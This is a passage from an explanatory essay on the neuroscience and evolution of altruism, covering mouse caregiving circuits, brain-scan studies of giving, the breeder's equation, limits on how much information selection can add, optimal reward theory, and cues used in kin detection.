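Márquez and colleagues (2015), in *Prosocial choice in rats depends on food-seeking behavior displayed by recipients*, removed some of this difficulty by using food. A rat chose between two sides of a maze. Both sides gave it the same food, but one side also fed its partner. Rats came to prefer that side, but only if the partner had been able to show that it wanted the food there. They gave up no food by helping, so the experiment provides little evidence about sacrifice, but it does indicate that rats respond to another rat's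 efforts to get something. Byrnes's worry about happy squeaks also applies here, because the behaviour of a hungry or fed partner could be rewarding to a rat that has no idea what its partner feels.

### Comforting between adult mice

Mice groom companions that are stressed or in pain. The most direct test of whether this behaviour is linked to parenting appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. Sociability alone did not explain this link. When the researchers silenced the preoptic neurons that had been active with pups, the mice comforted adults less. A pathway from the preoptic area to the dopamine system could increase or decrease both behaviours, and both behaviours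 triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

This is causal evidence that care for pups and comforting share neurons, at least in mice. Kohl and colleagues had earlier found that the galanin neurons barely responded to adults, and that stimulating their output to the ventral tegmental area did not change how mice treated adult intruders. The two results are compatible if comforting uses other neurons in the same region, or if the galanin neurons respond to adults only when those adults are distressed, which a healthy intruder would not be.

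The preoptic area is probably not the only route. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected mice in the back of the neck with melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom. The injected mice could not reach the spot, but their cagemates groomed them and licked it. The researchers traced this behavior to a circuit that starts in another part of the hypothalamus, releases vasopressin in the central amygdala, and continues to the ventral tegmental area. Killing the amygdala neurons in this circuit reduced comforting. Mice without oxytocin comforted their cagemates normally.

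Geng and colleagues also found higher levels of a stress hormone in mice that could see and smell a distressed cagemate through a transparent divider, but not touch it, than in mice that could touch it. A drug that blocks a receptor for stress signals made mice comfort their cagemates less. So a mouse may groom its cagemate partly because the cagemate's distress has upset it and grooming eases the groomer's stress.

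When mice could choose between a cagemate in pain and a healthy one, they spent more time with the one in pain. This counts against the simplest selfish explanation, that they act only to relieve their own distress, because going away should work just as well. Other selfish explanations remain. *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions the possibility that rodents approach a companion in trouble to prepare for a threat to themselves.

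Switching on the amygdala neurons with light made mice groom even healthy cagemates, and it made solitary mice lick at nothing. So at least some of these neurons help drive the movement itself, regardless of what the animal may feel toward others. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the experiments, recommends calling such acts "caregiving-like" and not equating them with human empathy.

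Similar doubts apply to mice that appear to revive unconscious companions. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, report that a bystander's actions help an anaesthetised mouse to wake, through a connection between the tongue and the brain. But the bystander need not intend to help. *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* points out that oxytocin makes mice investigate one another, and that when the anaesthetised mouse is lying on its back, investigation alone could bring the bystander to that mouse's mouth and eyes.

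Experience also affects comforting. Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, found that mice groomed after a stressful event later groomed stressed partners more, and that those that had received the most grooming gave the most. Dulling their sense of touch while they were being comforted weakened the effect. An inherited circuit may enable a mouse to comfort others, but how much it does so depends partly on how others have treated it.

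### Infant faces, donations and kidneys

Researchers can't destroy selected neurons in healthy people to test whether parental love depends on them, so they mostly use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity.

Glocker and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, showed photographs of infants to 16 women who had no children. The researchers had altered some of the faces to look more babyish, with rounder cheeks, higher foreheads and bigger eyes, and others to look less so. The more babyish the face was, the more active the nucleus accumbens was. This response can't have come from the rewards of raising their own children, but the women may have learned it from a lifetime of seeing babies, dolls and cartoon animals.

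According to Jamieson and Kohl, mothers' reward areas often respond more strongly in brain scans to their own infant than to an unfamiliar one, and the response is associated with measures of attachment. A mother can't inherit the ability to recognise a particular baby, so the extra response must involve learning. An inherited response to babyish faces could start that learning, but the scans can't establish that it does.

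In *Neural responses to taxation and voluntary giving reveal motives for charitable donations* (2007), Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while money moved from their accounts to a local food bank. The women could choose whether to make some transfers, while others were compulsory, like a tax. Reward areas responded when the food bank gained money even if the women had no choice, and responded more when they gave voluntarily. Women whose reward areas responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave about twice as often as the other women when they had the choice.

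The compulsory transfers are informative because nobody can take credit for paying a tax. The response to them seems to reflect some satisfaction that the food bank was better off, and probably not pride in being generous. That is some evidence of prosocial values, though the women may have learned to value food banks the way people learn to value anything else.

Music and money also activate reward areas. Money is especially awkward for anyone who wants to infer an inherited drive from a scan, because people have to learn to want it. A version of Bayes' rule makes the problem explicit:

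odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(activity | inherited social drive) / P(activity | learned value)

Suppose that the nucleus accumbens would respond 90% of the time whether a person had an inherited drive to help or had merely learned to value helping. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so a scan showing this response doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. The scan could still be good evidence that she values helping, but not evidence of whether that value was inherited or learned.

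Drug experiments test more directly whether reward systems affect generosity. In *The dopaminergic reward system underpins gender differences in social preferences*, Soutschek and colleagues (2017) gave volunteers a drug that reduces the action of dopamine and asked them to divide money. The drug made women more selfish and men more generous. Dopamine evidently affects generosity, but these opposite effects fit better with it supporting whatever a person already finds worthwhile than with it simply making everyone kinder. Upbringing could explain why the women and men differed in what they found worthwhile.

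Donating a kidney to a stranger is undoubtedly a sacrifice, which makes donors useful for studying altruism. *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (Marsh et al., 2014) compared 19 such donors with 20 other people. The donors' right amygdala was larger on average and responded more to frightened faces. Psychopathic people tend to show the reverse. *Extraordinary altruists exhibit enhanced self–other overlap in neural responses to distress* (Brethel-Haurwitz et al., 2018) found that the anterior insula's responses to a stranger's pain and to one's own pain were more alike in donors than in other people.

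These findings concern how strongly someone registers another person's distress, not how rewarding it is to relieve that distress. They are consistent with Byrnes's circuit, in which such a signal comes before the reward, but also with several other theories. The studies were small, and they scanned people who had already donated, so some of the differences could be effects of a lifetime of paying attention to others.

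### Preston's offspring-care model

The psychologist Stephanie Preston has proposed an evolutionary link between all these cases. In *The origins of altruism in offspring care* (2013), she argues that the urge to rush to someone in trouble evolved from the urge that makes a mother rat carry her scattered pups back to the nest. Genes for retrieving pups could spread through kin selection. The cues that trigger retrieval, such as helplessness and cries of distress, can also come from another mother's young or from an adult, who can then set off some of the same response.

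The model predicts that people will help most readily when a victim is vulnerable and obviously distressed and needs immediate help that the observer knows how to give. A strong swimmer should feel a stronger urge to save a drowning child than a weak swimmer does. The model also predicts hesitation. Virgin rats avoid pups before they learn to care for them, and Preston thinks that people also have opposing tendencies to approach and avoid someone in distress. On this account, a bystander who freezes may have the same circuit as one who helps, but with the tendency to avoid outweighing the tendency to approach.

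Sun, Hong and colleagues' mouse experiments support the model better than any evidence available when it was proposed. If helping evolved from parenting, the two should share neurons, and good parents should tend to be good helpers. The experiments found both in mice. The kidney donors' strong response to fearful faces may also fit the model. Marsh and others have suggested that these faces, with their wide eyes and raised brows, somewhat resemble infants' faces, so the donors could be responding to apparent helplessness.

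Some of Preston's other evidence has held up less well. She listed ten features that retrieving pups and helping adults have in common, including support from oxytocin. But voles can bond without the oxytocin receptor, and mice can comfort each other without oxytocin. Another shared feature was the involvement of the dopamine system, which she herself described as general-purpose. Since this system also responds to cocaine, its involvement in both behaviours is weak evidence that one evolved from the other.

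Shared neurons also don't show how parental care and helping between adults evolved. Evolution might have extended a parenting circuit to adults, or both behaviours might depend on something older, such as a tendency to approach and groom other animals. Comparing related species could help distinguish these possibilities. If Preston is right, changes in how a lineage cares for its young should tend to lead to changes in how its adults treat each other.

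Preston's model is also least informative about some of the most impressive human altruism. A person who gives a kidney to a stranger goes through medical tests over weeks or months and may never have met the recipient. There is no crying to respond to, and the donor has plenty of time to back out. Preston could reasonably reply that her model is meant to explain the urge to respond to immediate need, and that people can reach other decisions by thinking. But then offspring care supplies at most the beginnings of a concern that people can extend to someone they will never see.

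### From a mouse's reward to a person's values

For reward to explain human altruism, an inherited circuit must detect someone in need and send reward when things improve for them, and that reward must train a lasting concern for the person's good. Experiments on mice establish that inherited neurons can cause parental care, and that dopamine released during contact with a pup improves later care. Causal evidence also supports extending this explanation to comforting adults, but it comes from far fewer experiments.

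People probably have a working version of the same circuit, because the preoptic area is an old part of the brain and damage to it disrupts care in another primate. But this is an inference from similarities between species. Human brain scans mostly pick up the reward areas that the circuit would use, and those areas also respond to music and money.

Rodent experiments can't test the last link, because a mouse can retrieve pups more efficiently without wanting anything for their sake. The closest evidence comes from the people who learned to care about a cartoon character and later gave up points to get it the gift card it wanted. Reward seemed to train their concern for another's happiness. However, the experimenters supplied that reward as points on a screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether inherited circuits supply enough reward to train such concern in ordinary life. Nobody has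 yet followed the whole chain, from an inherited social reward to a lasting prosocial value, in a single species.

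## How much evolutionary time the circuitry needed

The human brain roughly doubled in size over the last two million years, or about 80,000 generations of 25 years each. The critic in the 2022 discussion doubted that selection could have tuned reward circuits closely in that time. This problem is much more serious if selection had to build a circuit for care from nothing than if it only had to strengthen an old one or change what triggers it. Even a finished circuit might have needed constant readjustment if the growing brain kept learning different things from the same rewards.

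### Care that is older than humans

Humans probably inherited the basic circuit for parental care from much earlier mammals. Neurons in the preoptic area drive parental care in mice, and damage there disrupts care in rats, sheep and marmosets, so the common ancestor of these animals, which was also ours, probably had some version of the circuit. Chen, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, put the split between the human and mouse lineages at about 90 million years ago. If the circuit is at least that old, about 98% of its history had passed before the human brain began its recent growth. Feeding the young with milk is older still, since all living mammals do it, including the platypus, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 160 million years ago.

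Some of the triggers look old too. Jamieson and Kohl report that hormones such as progesterone, prolactin and oxytocin rise and fall during pregnancy and after birth across mammals, and that the main parts of the parenting circuit have many receptors for them. In mothers, changes in grey matter track these hormone levels and correlate with how responsive the mothers later are to infants.

Paternal care is harder to explain this way. *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice* reports that both parents give robust care in about 5% of mammal species, nearly all of them monogamous. Human fathers therefore probably did not inherit their care from a long line of caring fathers. But male house mice have the necessary neurons and start to care for pups about three weeks after mating, so a lineage could evolve paternal care by changing when males use a circuit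 they already have. If Preston's offspring-care model is right, helping other adults also began with an old circuit that came to respond to more things.

### How fast selection can strengthen a drive

Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how quickly selection will change a trait:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the average parent lies above the average of the whole generation, counting each parent once for every surviving child. R is how far the next generation's average moves. The term h² is a narrower kind of heritability than twin studies usually report. It counts only genetic effects that add together, because parents pass these on most reliably.

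Suppose that h² is 0.3 for the strength of people's drive to care for children, and that S is 0.01 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.) This is very weak selection. Someone whose drive was one standard deviation above average would have only 1% more surviving children than the average person. If the average is two, that comes to one extra child for every 50 such people. Then:

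R = 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 standard deviations per generation

At 0.003 standard deviations per generation, raising the average by one standard deviation takes about 333 generations, or some 8,300 years. The average person would then have as strong a drive as someone who ranked above 84% of the original population.

This calculation assumes that selection keeps acting in the same direction, that heritability stays the same, and that a stronger drive doesn't harm other traits that selection favours. These assumptions can't hold indefinitely, because over 80,000 generations the same calculation gives an absurd shift of 240 standard deviations. Long before that, either selection would use up the existing variation and further change would depend on new mutations, or the drive would become so strong that strengthening it further did more harm than good. Still, two million years was ample time for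 a change of a few standard deviations, provided that selection consistently favoured it.

Selection must also outweigh *genetic drift*, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more descendants. In standard deviations of the trait, drift typically moves the average over t generations by about:

√(h² × t / Nₑ)

Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals who breed. With Nₑ = 10,000 and t = 333, the effect of chance is √(0.3 × 333 / 10,000), or about 0.1. Selection therefore has about ten times as much effect as chance in this example.

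Ancient DNA gives some idea of how fast selection has changed people. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, Akbari, Barton and colleagues (2024) compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably changed which variants were common. A genetic score that predicts body fat today fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. That is somewhat slower than in the example, and the real gap is wider, because a standard deviation of a genetic score is a smaller change than a standard deviation of the trait itself. The result concerns body fat during a period when farming was changing people's diets, so it is evidence about how fast selection can act, not about whether it acted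 on kindness.

### Inherited differences between two species of deer mice

The best evidence that selection can adjust parental care comes from two American mouse species that, according to Chen and colleagues, separated only about two million years ago. Deer mice are promiscuous and the fathers do little for their pups, whereas oldfield mice are monogamous and the fathers lick pups, huddle over them and build nests about as much as the mothers do.

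Such differences need not be genetic. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes island and mainland deer mice that differ in aggression in the wild, but whose offspring show no inherited difference when raised in the same laboratory. In *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017) therefore swapped newborn deer mice and oldfield mice within a day of birth. When the swapped mice had pups, they nearly always behaved like their biological species, not like the parents that had raised them. The exceptions were male deer mice raised by oldfield parents, which licked and retrieved their pups even less than other male deer mice. If mice learned good parenting from their own parents, these males should have licked and retrieved their pups more.

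The two species can interbreed, so the researchers could also look for the genes involved. They bred 769 second-generation hybrids, each with its own mixture of the two genomes, and recorded how they treated their pups. Twelve regions of the genome affected parental care, and eight of them had different effects in males and females. One region affected how much fathers huddled, licked and retrieved their pups. Another affected nest building in both sexes but none of the other behaviours.

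That second region contains the gene for vasopressin, which was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice as in that of oldfield mice. When Bendesky and colleagues put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, they built poorer nests but licked, huddled and retrieved as before. Selection could apparently change nest building without disrupting these other behaviours, so parental care does not seem so delicately balanced that any adjustment disturbs all of it. Huddling and licking are less independent of each other. Their correlation among male hybrids was 0.88, so a gene that changed one would often change the other.

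Chen and colleagues sorted 52,121 neurons from in and around the preoptic area into 53 groups and found that only four groups differed in size between oldfield mice and deer mice. Oldfield mice had about 1.6 times as many of one type of galanin neuron, which becomes active during parenting in house mice. Deer mice, the less attentive parents, had more oxytocin neurons, which is another difficulty for accounts that treat oxytocin as the source of love. Most types of neuron were about equally common in both species, which fits with evolution adjusting the size of an old circuit, but a comparison of two species can't establish that the extra galanin neurons cause the extra care.

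Oldfield mice have also evolved a type of adrenal cell that researchers have not found in any other animal. Their adrenal glands are about six times as heavy as those of deer mice, relative to body weight, and the new cells produce a hormone called 20α-OHP. The Zuckerman Institute's *Some Mice May Owe Their Monogamy to a Newly Evolved Type of Cell* reports that 17% of deer mice given this hormone groomed their pups and carried them back to the nest, while none did so without it. The researchers estimated from the number of accumulated mutations that the cell type evolved within the past 20,000 years.

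In Science Media Centre Spain's *New cell type promotes parental care in mice* (2024), cell biologist Fernando Martínez García considers the work very solid but notes that nobody yet understands how the hormone leads both parents to care for their young. He is also puzzled that the hormone does not strengthen the bond between mates. It acts on the brain through receptors for a common inhibitory messenger, so evolution seems to have added new cells that boost an existing circuit from outside rather than building a second circuit.

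Mice have much shorter generations than people. At one generation a year, the two species have had two million generations since they separated, while the human lineage had 80,000 in the same time. That rate is probably too slow for mice, since the researchers paired them at two to three months old. Mouse evolution over 20,000 years would therefore span at least 20,000 generations, which would take humans half a million years. That is still only a quarter of the two million years in question.

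### Foxes that people bred for tameness

A Russian experiment on silver foxes shows what very strong selection can do in a few generations. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the experimenters selected about the tamest 10% in each generation. By the sixth generation, some foxes, which the experimenters called the elite, approached people eagerly, as dogs do. *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a Scientific American account by Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut, says that the elite made up 2% of the selected foxes at that point and later about 70%.

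The breeder's equation helps to compare this with natural selection on people. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 10% lie on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so S is about 175 times as large as the 0.01 in the human example. Six rounds of such selection are equivalent to about 1,050 generations of the weaker selection, or some 26,000 years for humans. Weak selection on people could therefore produce as much change as was seen in the foxes, as long as it was steady.

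Belyaev started with farmed foxes, although popular accounts often call them wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and some animals were already unusually friendly. So Belyaev selected among genetic variants already present rather than waiting for mutations. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

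Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the *domestication syndrome*, the idea that selection for tameness also brings floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. They argue that foxes on the Canadian farms already had most of these traits before the experiment, and that drift in such small populations could explain large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that Lord and colleagues have a point about the foxes' origins but that their criteria are too strict. This dispute matters little here, because both sides can accept that the foxes' behaviour changed quickly and that part of the change was genetic.

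If anything, the foxes' history makes them a better comparison for human evolution. Prosocial behaviour is heritable in people today, so selection on it would also have had existing variation to act on. Lord and colleagues also note that the tame foxes inherit a different timing of the critical period in which young animals get used to others. Selection can therefore change when an animal learns whom to trust without specifying whom it will trust. But a fox that isn't afraid of people doesn't necessarily care about them, so the experiment is better evidence that selection can quickly weaken an opposing drive, such as fear of strangers, than that it can quickly create concern for others.

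### How much information selection can add to a genome

The breeder's equation describes how fast one trait can change, but a circuit with many parts needs many changes. Several researchers have tried to calculate how many changes selection could make, and they measure the result in bits of information. A position in DNA can hold any of four letters, so selection adds two bits if it determines which letter is there, and a fraction of a bit if it only makes one letter somewhat more likely.

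Motoo Kimura made the first such calculation in 1961. When a variant that makes up one in 1,024 copies of a gene spreads until everyone carries it, selection adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The rate is limited because individuals without the variant must leave fewer descendants, and a population can survive only so much reproductive failure. Kimura estimated a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation. In *A speed limit for evolution* (1995), Robert Worden applied a similar argument to the brain. He concluded that the human brain can differ from the chimpanzee's by at most about 5 kilobytes of genetic design information, or 40,000 bits.

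David MacKay showed in 2003 that sex can greatly raise the limit on how much information a population's genome gains per generation through selection. Without sex, useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and all but one lineage eventually dies out. Sex combines these mutations in the same descendants, so selection can favour many at once. In MacKay's model, an asexual population gains at most about one bit per generation, while a sexual one can gain about as many bits as the square root of the number of genome positions under selection. With a million such positions, that is on the order of 1,000 bits.

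Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents of each offspring. C is the cost of selection, a measure in bits of how unequally individuals reproduce. The early limits were roughly C, so the new limit is about N times higher.

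The difference arises because weak selection can add more information per unit of cost than strong selection. Suppose that one animal in a population of 100 carries a useful variant and only that animal's line reproduces. The variant takes over in one generation, which adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection makes the variant only slightly more likely to spread than it would be by chance. This adds much less information, but the cost falls by an even larger factor, so selection can add up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Under strong selection, much of the cost comes from making the variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models, so they missed the greater efficiency of weak selection.

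Hledík and colleagues illustrate the new limit with an effective population of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03. The limits look very different over the 80,000 generations in which the human brain grew:

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total in 80,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Early limit, with a cost of 0.03 | 0.03 | 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes |
| One bit per generation, for illustration | 1 | 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes |
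| Limit of Hledík and colleagues, with the same cost | 600 | 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes |

The last row is an upper limit, and real evolution probably stayed well below it. Some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and some reverses earlier changes when conditions shift. Some selection also only preserves information already in the genome, which mutations continually erode.

Ten kilobytes would be very little information for building a whole brain, but a lot for adjusting an existing one. Setting the strength of a drive to within one part in 1,024 takes ten bits, so 80 such settings take 800 bits. That is 1% of the total in the middle row, leaving 99% for the immune system, teeth and everything else that was evolving. Only the lowest limit in the table would make this difficult, and it rests on models that leave out chance. The information limits are a more serious problem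 for the view that humans evolved an elaborate new social circuit in the last two million years.

### Whether a bigger brain needs different rewards

The strongest part of the objection concerns brain growth. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward evolution should give to a learner if all that counts is the learner's fitness. This is now called the *optimal reward problem*:

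r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life a particular learner leads when it learns from reward r, F is the fitness that results from that life, and E is the average over the environments the learner might face. The best reward often differs from fitness itself. In one simulation, fitness depended only on avoiding hunger, but the simulated animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best rewards made thirst unpleasant too, because this helped the animal learn what it needed to do.

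In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed that if a learner can plan only a few steps ahead, a reward for something useful along the way can make up for that limit. A learner with unlimited foresight and a correct model of the world would not need this help. So when evolution changes the learner, the best reward can change too, as the critic suspected.

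Suppose that sharing a meal costs 1 unit of reward now and that the recipient returns a favour worth 3 units ten months later. An animal counts a reward that is one month away at only a fraction γ of its value, and it also has an inherited reward, b, for sharing. It will share if:

b + 3 × γ¹⁰ > 1

For a short-sighted animal with γ = 0.8, the future favour is worth only 3 × 0.107 = 0.32, so it shares only if b is more than 0.68. For a more far-sighted animal with γ = 0.95, the favour is worth 3 × 0.599 = 1.80, so it shares even without an inherited reward. If the far-sighted animal inherits b = 0.7 from short-sighted ancestors, it will share even when the expected favour, before discounting, is worth only slightly more than 0.5, half of what it gives up. Selection would then favour a smaller b.

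In this example, the outdated setting makes the animal too generous. A cleverer brain could also make its owner not generous enough, by getting better at winning smiles through flattery or at avoiding thoughts about someone else's suffering. The objection is right that brain growth could require new settings, but it doesn't follow that people with the old settings would have cared about nobody.

Selection also had a long time to make the corrections. If the brain grew from about 700 to 1,400 millilitres over 80,000 generations, it grew by less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation on average. Adults alive today commonly differ by 100 millilitres or more, over 10,000 times as much, and people with larger and smaller brains alike love their families. The reward settings evidently work across far more variation in brain size than one generation of growth would have produced. Even if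 the best setting for some drive moved by ten standard deviations over that period, selection would have needed to shift the average by only 0.000125 standard deviations per generation, a twenty-fourth of the rate in the earlier example. This argument is weaker if the brain grew in bursts, or if its organisation changed in ways that its volume doesn't reflect.

Some rewards may have needed little correction because they depend on signals that stayed the same. In Byrnes's theory, for example, the brainstem's pain signal trains a child's brain to recognise pain, and it can train a larger cortex in the same way as a smaller one. The child's response to a friend's pain could still change with brain size, because it depends on how well the child plans and what else the child has learned.

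Comparisons between primates suggest that brain size may not matter much in practice. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Judith Burkart and colleagues gave 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans, the same chance to deliver food to others without getting any themselves. By far the best predictor of how much a species helped was how much care its infants received from animals other than their mothers, and humans fitted this pattern. Marmosets and tamarins, which have tiny brains and share the work of raising infants, helped more than chimpanzees did.

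Humans have large brains and are among the most helpful species, which is not what one might expect if every increase in brain size tended to upset inherited kindness. Marmosets and tamarins are close relatives and may have inherited their helpfulness from one ancestor, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of species suggests. The comparison also can't show how much selection had to adjust the rewards in each lineage to keep its members helpful.

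### Evolving rewards in simulated groups

Simulations can test whether selection produces social rewards that nobody programmed in. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used two games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. In the first, five learners collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Mohamed and colleagues later used the same game but had to add a preference for others' welfare by hand. In the second, apples grow back only if the players leave enough unpicked.

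Each learner had a small inherited network that turned the other players' rewards into extra reward for itself. Learning took place within each game, while selection changed the inherited networks over a much longer period. The researchers put the groups together in several ways:

| How selection worked | Result |
|---|---|
| No inherited social reward | Total reward fell to about zero in the cleaning game |
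| Individual social rewards, random groups | No better in the cleaning game, and moderately better in the other |
| Individual social rewards, cooperators grouped with cooperators | Very good in both games |
| One social reward shared by the whole group, with selection on the group's total | About as good, even in random groups |

More time would not have helped the learners in random groups, because cleaning the river fed the others and put the cleaners at a disadvantage. Altruists in the model of paired organisms also did worse until they met mainly other altruists. In the version with a shared reward, all five players had identical networks, so they were like clones for this trait, while human groups are far less uniform.

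The evolved networks also give some evidence about how precise social rewards must be. In the cleaning game, it was enough for a learner to find other players' rewards rewarding. The second game seemed to need a more complex combination, perhaps to stop others from taking too many apples. This supports the critic's worry that a changing social world would require different settings. But one layer of the networks ended up with arbitrary positive values, which Wang and colleagues think selection had little reason to make more specific, so some settings could vary widely.

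A reward that responded to what other players had recently received was more stable and generally worked better than one that responded to what they expected to receive, probably because the second was of little use until the players had learned to predict their own rewards. This modestly supports the idea that inherited rewards work best when they depend on signals that don't have to be learned. However, the simulation gave every player perfect information about the others' rewards, which no brain has, so it leaves out the problem that Byrnes's circuit is meant to solve.

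### Where the selection pressure came from

All these calculations assume that selection favoured kinder people. This is easy to accept for care within families. A human baby dies without years of care, so genes that weakened its parents' concern would have been at a disadvantage in every generation. Sharing infant care would have extended this selection pressure to grandparents, siblings and perhaps neighbours.

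Kindness beyond the family needs other explanations. One is reciprocity, in which people gain by helping those who will help them later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions doubts about whether our ancestors had enough repeated one-to-one dealings for some of the best-known models to apply. It also suggests that if people rarely met outsiders, a simple, undiscriminating concern for whoever was around would mostly have benefited relatives and people likely to return the help. Selection could have favoured this concern, which would also have needed less tuning, over a more selective mechanism that took more resources to evolve and run.

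Samuel Bowles (2006) proposed that war supplied much of the pressure. In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, he argued that groups with more altruists won more conflicts and took over the losers' territory. A simplified version of the condition for altruism to spread resembles Hamilton's rule:

F × B > C

Altruism can spread if F × B is greater than C, where F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, B is the total benefit one altruist brings to the group, and C is what the altruist loses. B and C are measured in expected offspring. Bowles estimated from genetic data on foraging peoples that F was about 0.08, so the group must gain more than 12.5 times what the altruist loses. That is a lot, but a defeated group could lose nearly everything. Bowles added that customs such as food sharing and monogamy reduce the altruist's disadvantage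 within the group. If they halve C, the threshold falls to 6.25 times the altruist's original loss.

In *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, Kevin Langergraber and colleagues (2011) re-examined the genetic part of the argument. Their estimates of F for human groups were lower than the earlier ones and no higher than those for chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, at rates the researchers considered similar to human rates, yet they do not cooperate as humans do. Group conflict may still have contributed to human cooperation, but something else must explain the difference between the species.

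Other critics doubt that early war was common enough. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), and classified most as homicides and a minority as acts of war. Recent foragers may be a poor guide to people who lived 100,000 years ago, since many have lost their best land to farmers and live under states that suppress fighting. But if war was rare or occurred only in some periods, B would usually have been small, and selection for self-sacrifice would have been weak or intermittent. The breeder's equation predicts rapid change only when S keeps the same sign, so for kindness beyond the family, the consistency of selection is a bigger uncertainty than the number of years.

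## Why family care survives in unfamiliar environments

Daily life has changed greatly since the human brain reached its present size, but parents still get up at night for their babies, and most adults would still do a great deal for a brother or sister. An inherited circuit responds only to its own inputs, so it can keep working in a new environment if those inputs are still there. Birds that feed whatever chick is in their nest, for example, get the same cue on a city balcony as in a forest. The critic in the 2022 discussion thought that finely tuned rewards should have failed by now. Whether that objection holds depends on which cues human family care relies on and whether modern life has removed them.

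### Estimating relatedness from cues

People cannot see whether someone shares their genes. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain estimates relatedness by combining proxy cues about each familiar person into a single quantity, the *kinship index*. In this model, the index feeds two separate systems. One makes people more willing to help close relatives, consistent with Hamilton's rule. The other makes them averse to sex with close relatives, which is more likely to produce children with two copies of the same harmful gene.

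Lieberman and colleagues expected people to recognize siblings by two cues. The better one is seeing your own mother look after a newborn, since that baby is almost certainly your sibling. Only the older child of a pair can use this *maternal cue*, because the younger one wasn't there to see the older one's infancy. The researchers predicted that the younger child would rely instead on the number of years the two lived together while growing up.

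They also argued that children can't learn which cues indicate relatedness, because they would already have to know who their relatives are to do so. The argument is good, but it makes the problem of information inaccessibility more pressing, because "my mother" is itself a learned concept. Perhaps the brain works in stages. A baby could learn to recognise its mother from her smell, voice and milk, much as a chick imprints on a hen, and a crude detector for newborns could later respond to a baby in her arms. The model describes what the brain computes but not which neurons do it. It doesn't mention reward either, though the index could act like Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting and determine how much a sibling's welfare affects a person's own reward.

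### Older and younger siblings

Researchers can't assign children to families at random, so Lieberman and colleagues used the differences between existing families. More than 600 people took part. In the study of altruism, 154 people answered questions about 287 siblings, including how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other questions measured disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling, and how wrong people considered incest between a brother and sister they didn't know.

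The table shows how strongly each answer was correlated with years of living together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Without the maternal cue | With the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

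People who had seen their mother care for a newborn sibling were very willing to help that sibling, however long the two had lived together. Without that cue, willingness rose with the years they had lived together and took 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. The two kinds of outcome followed the same pattern, which is the main evidence that both depend on a single estimate.

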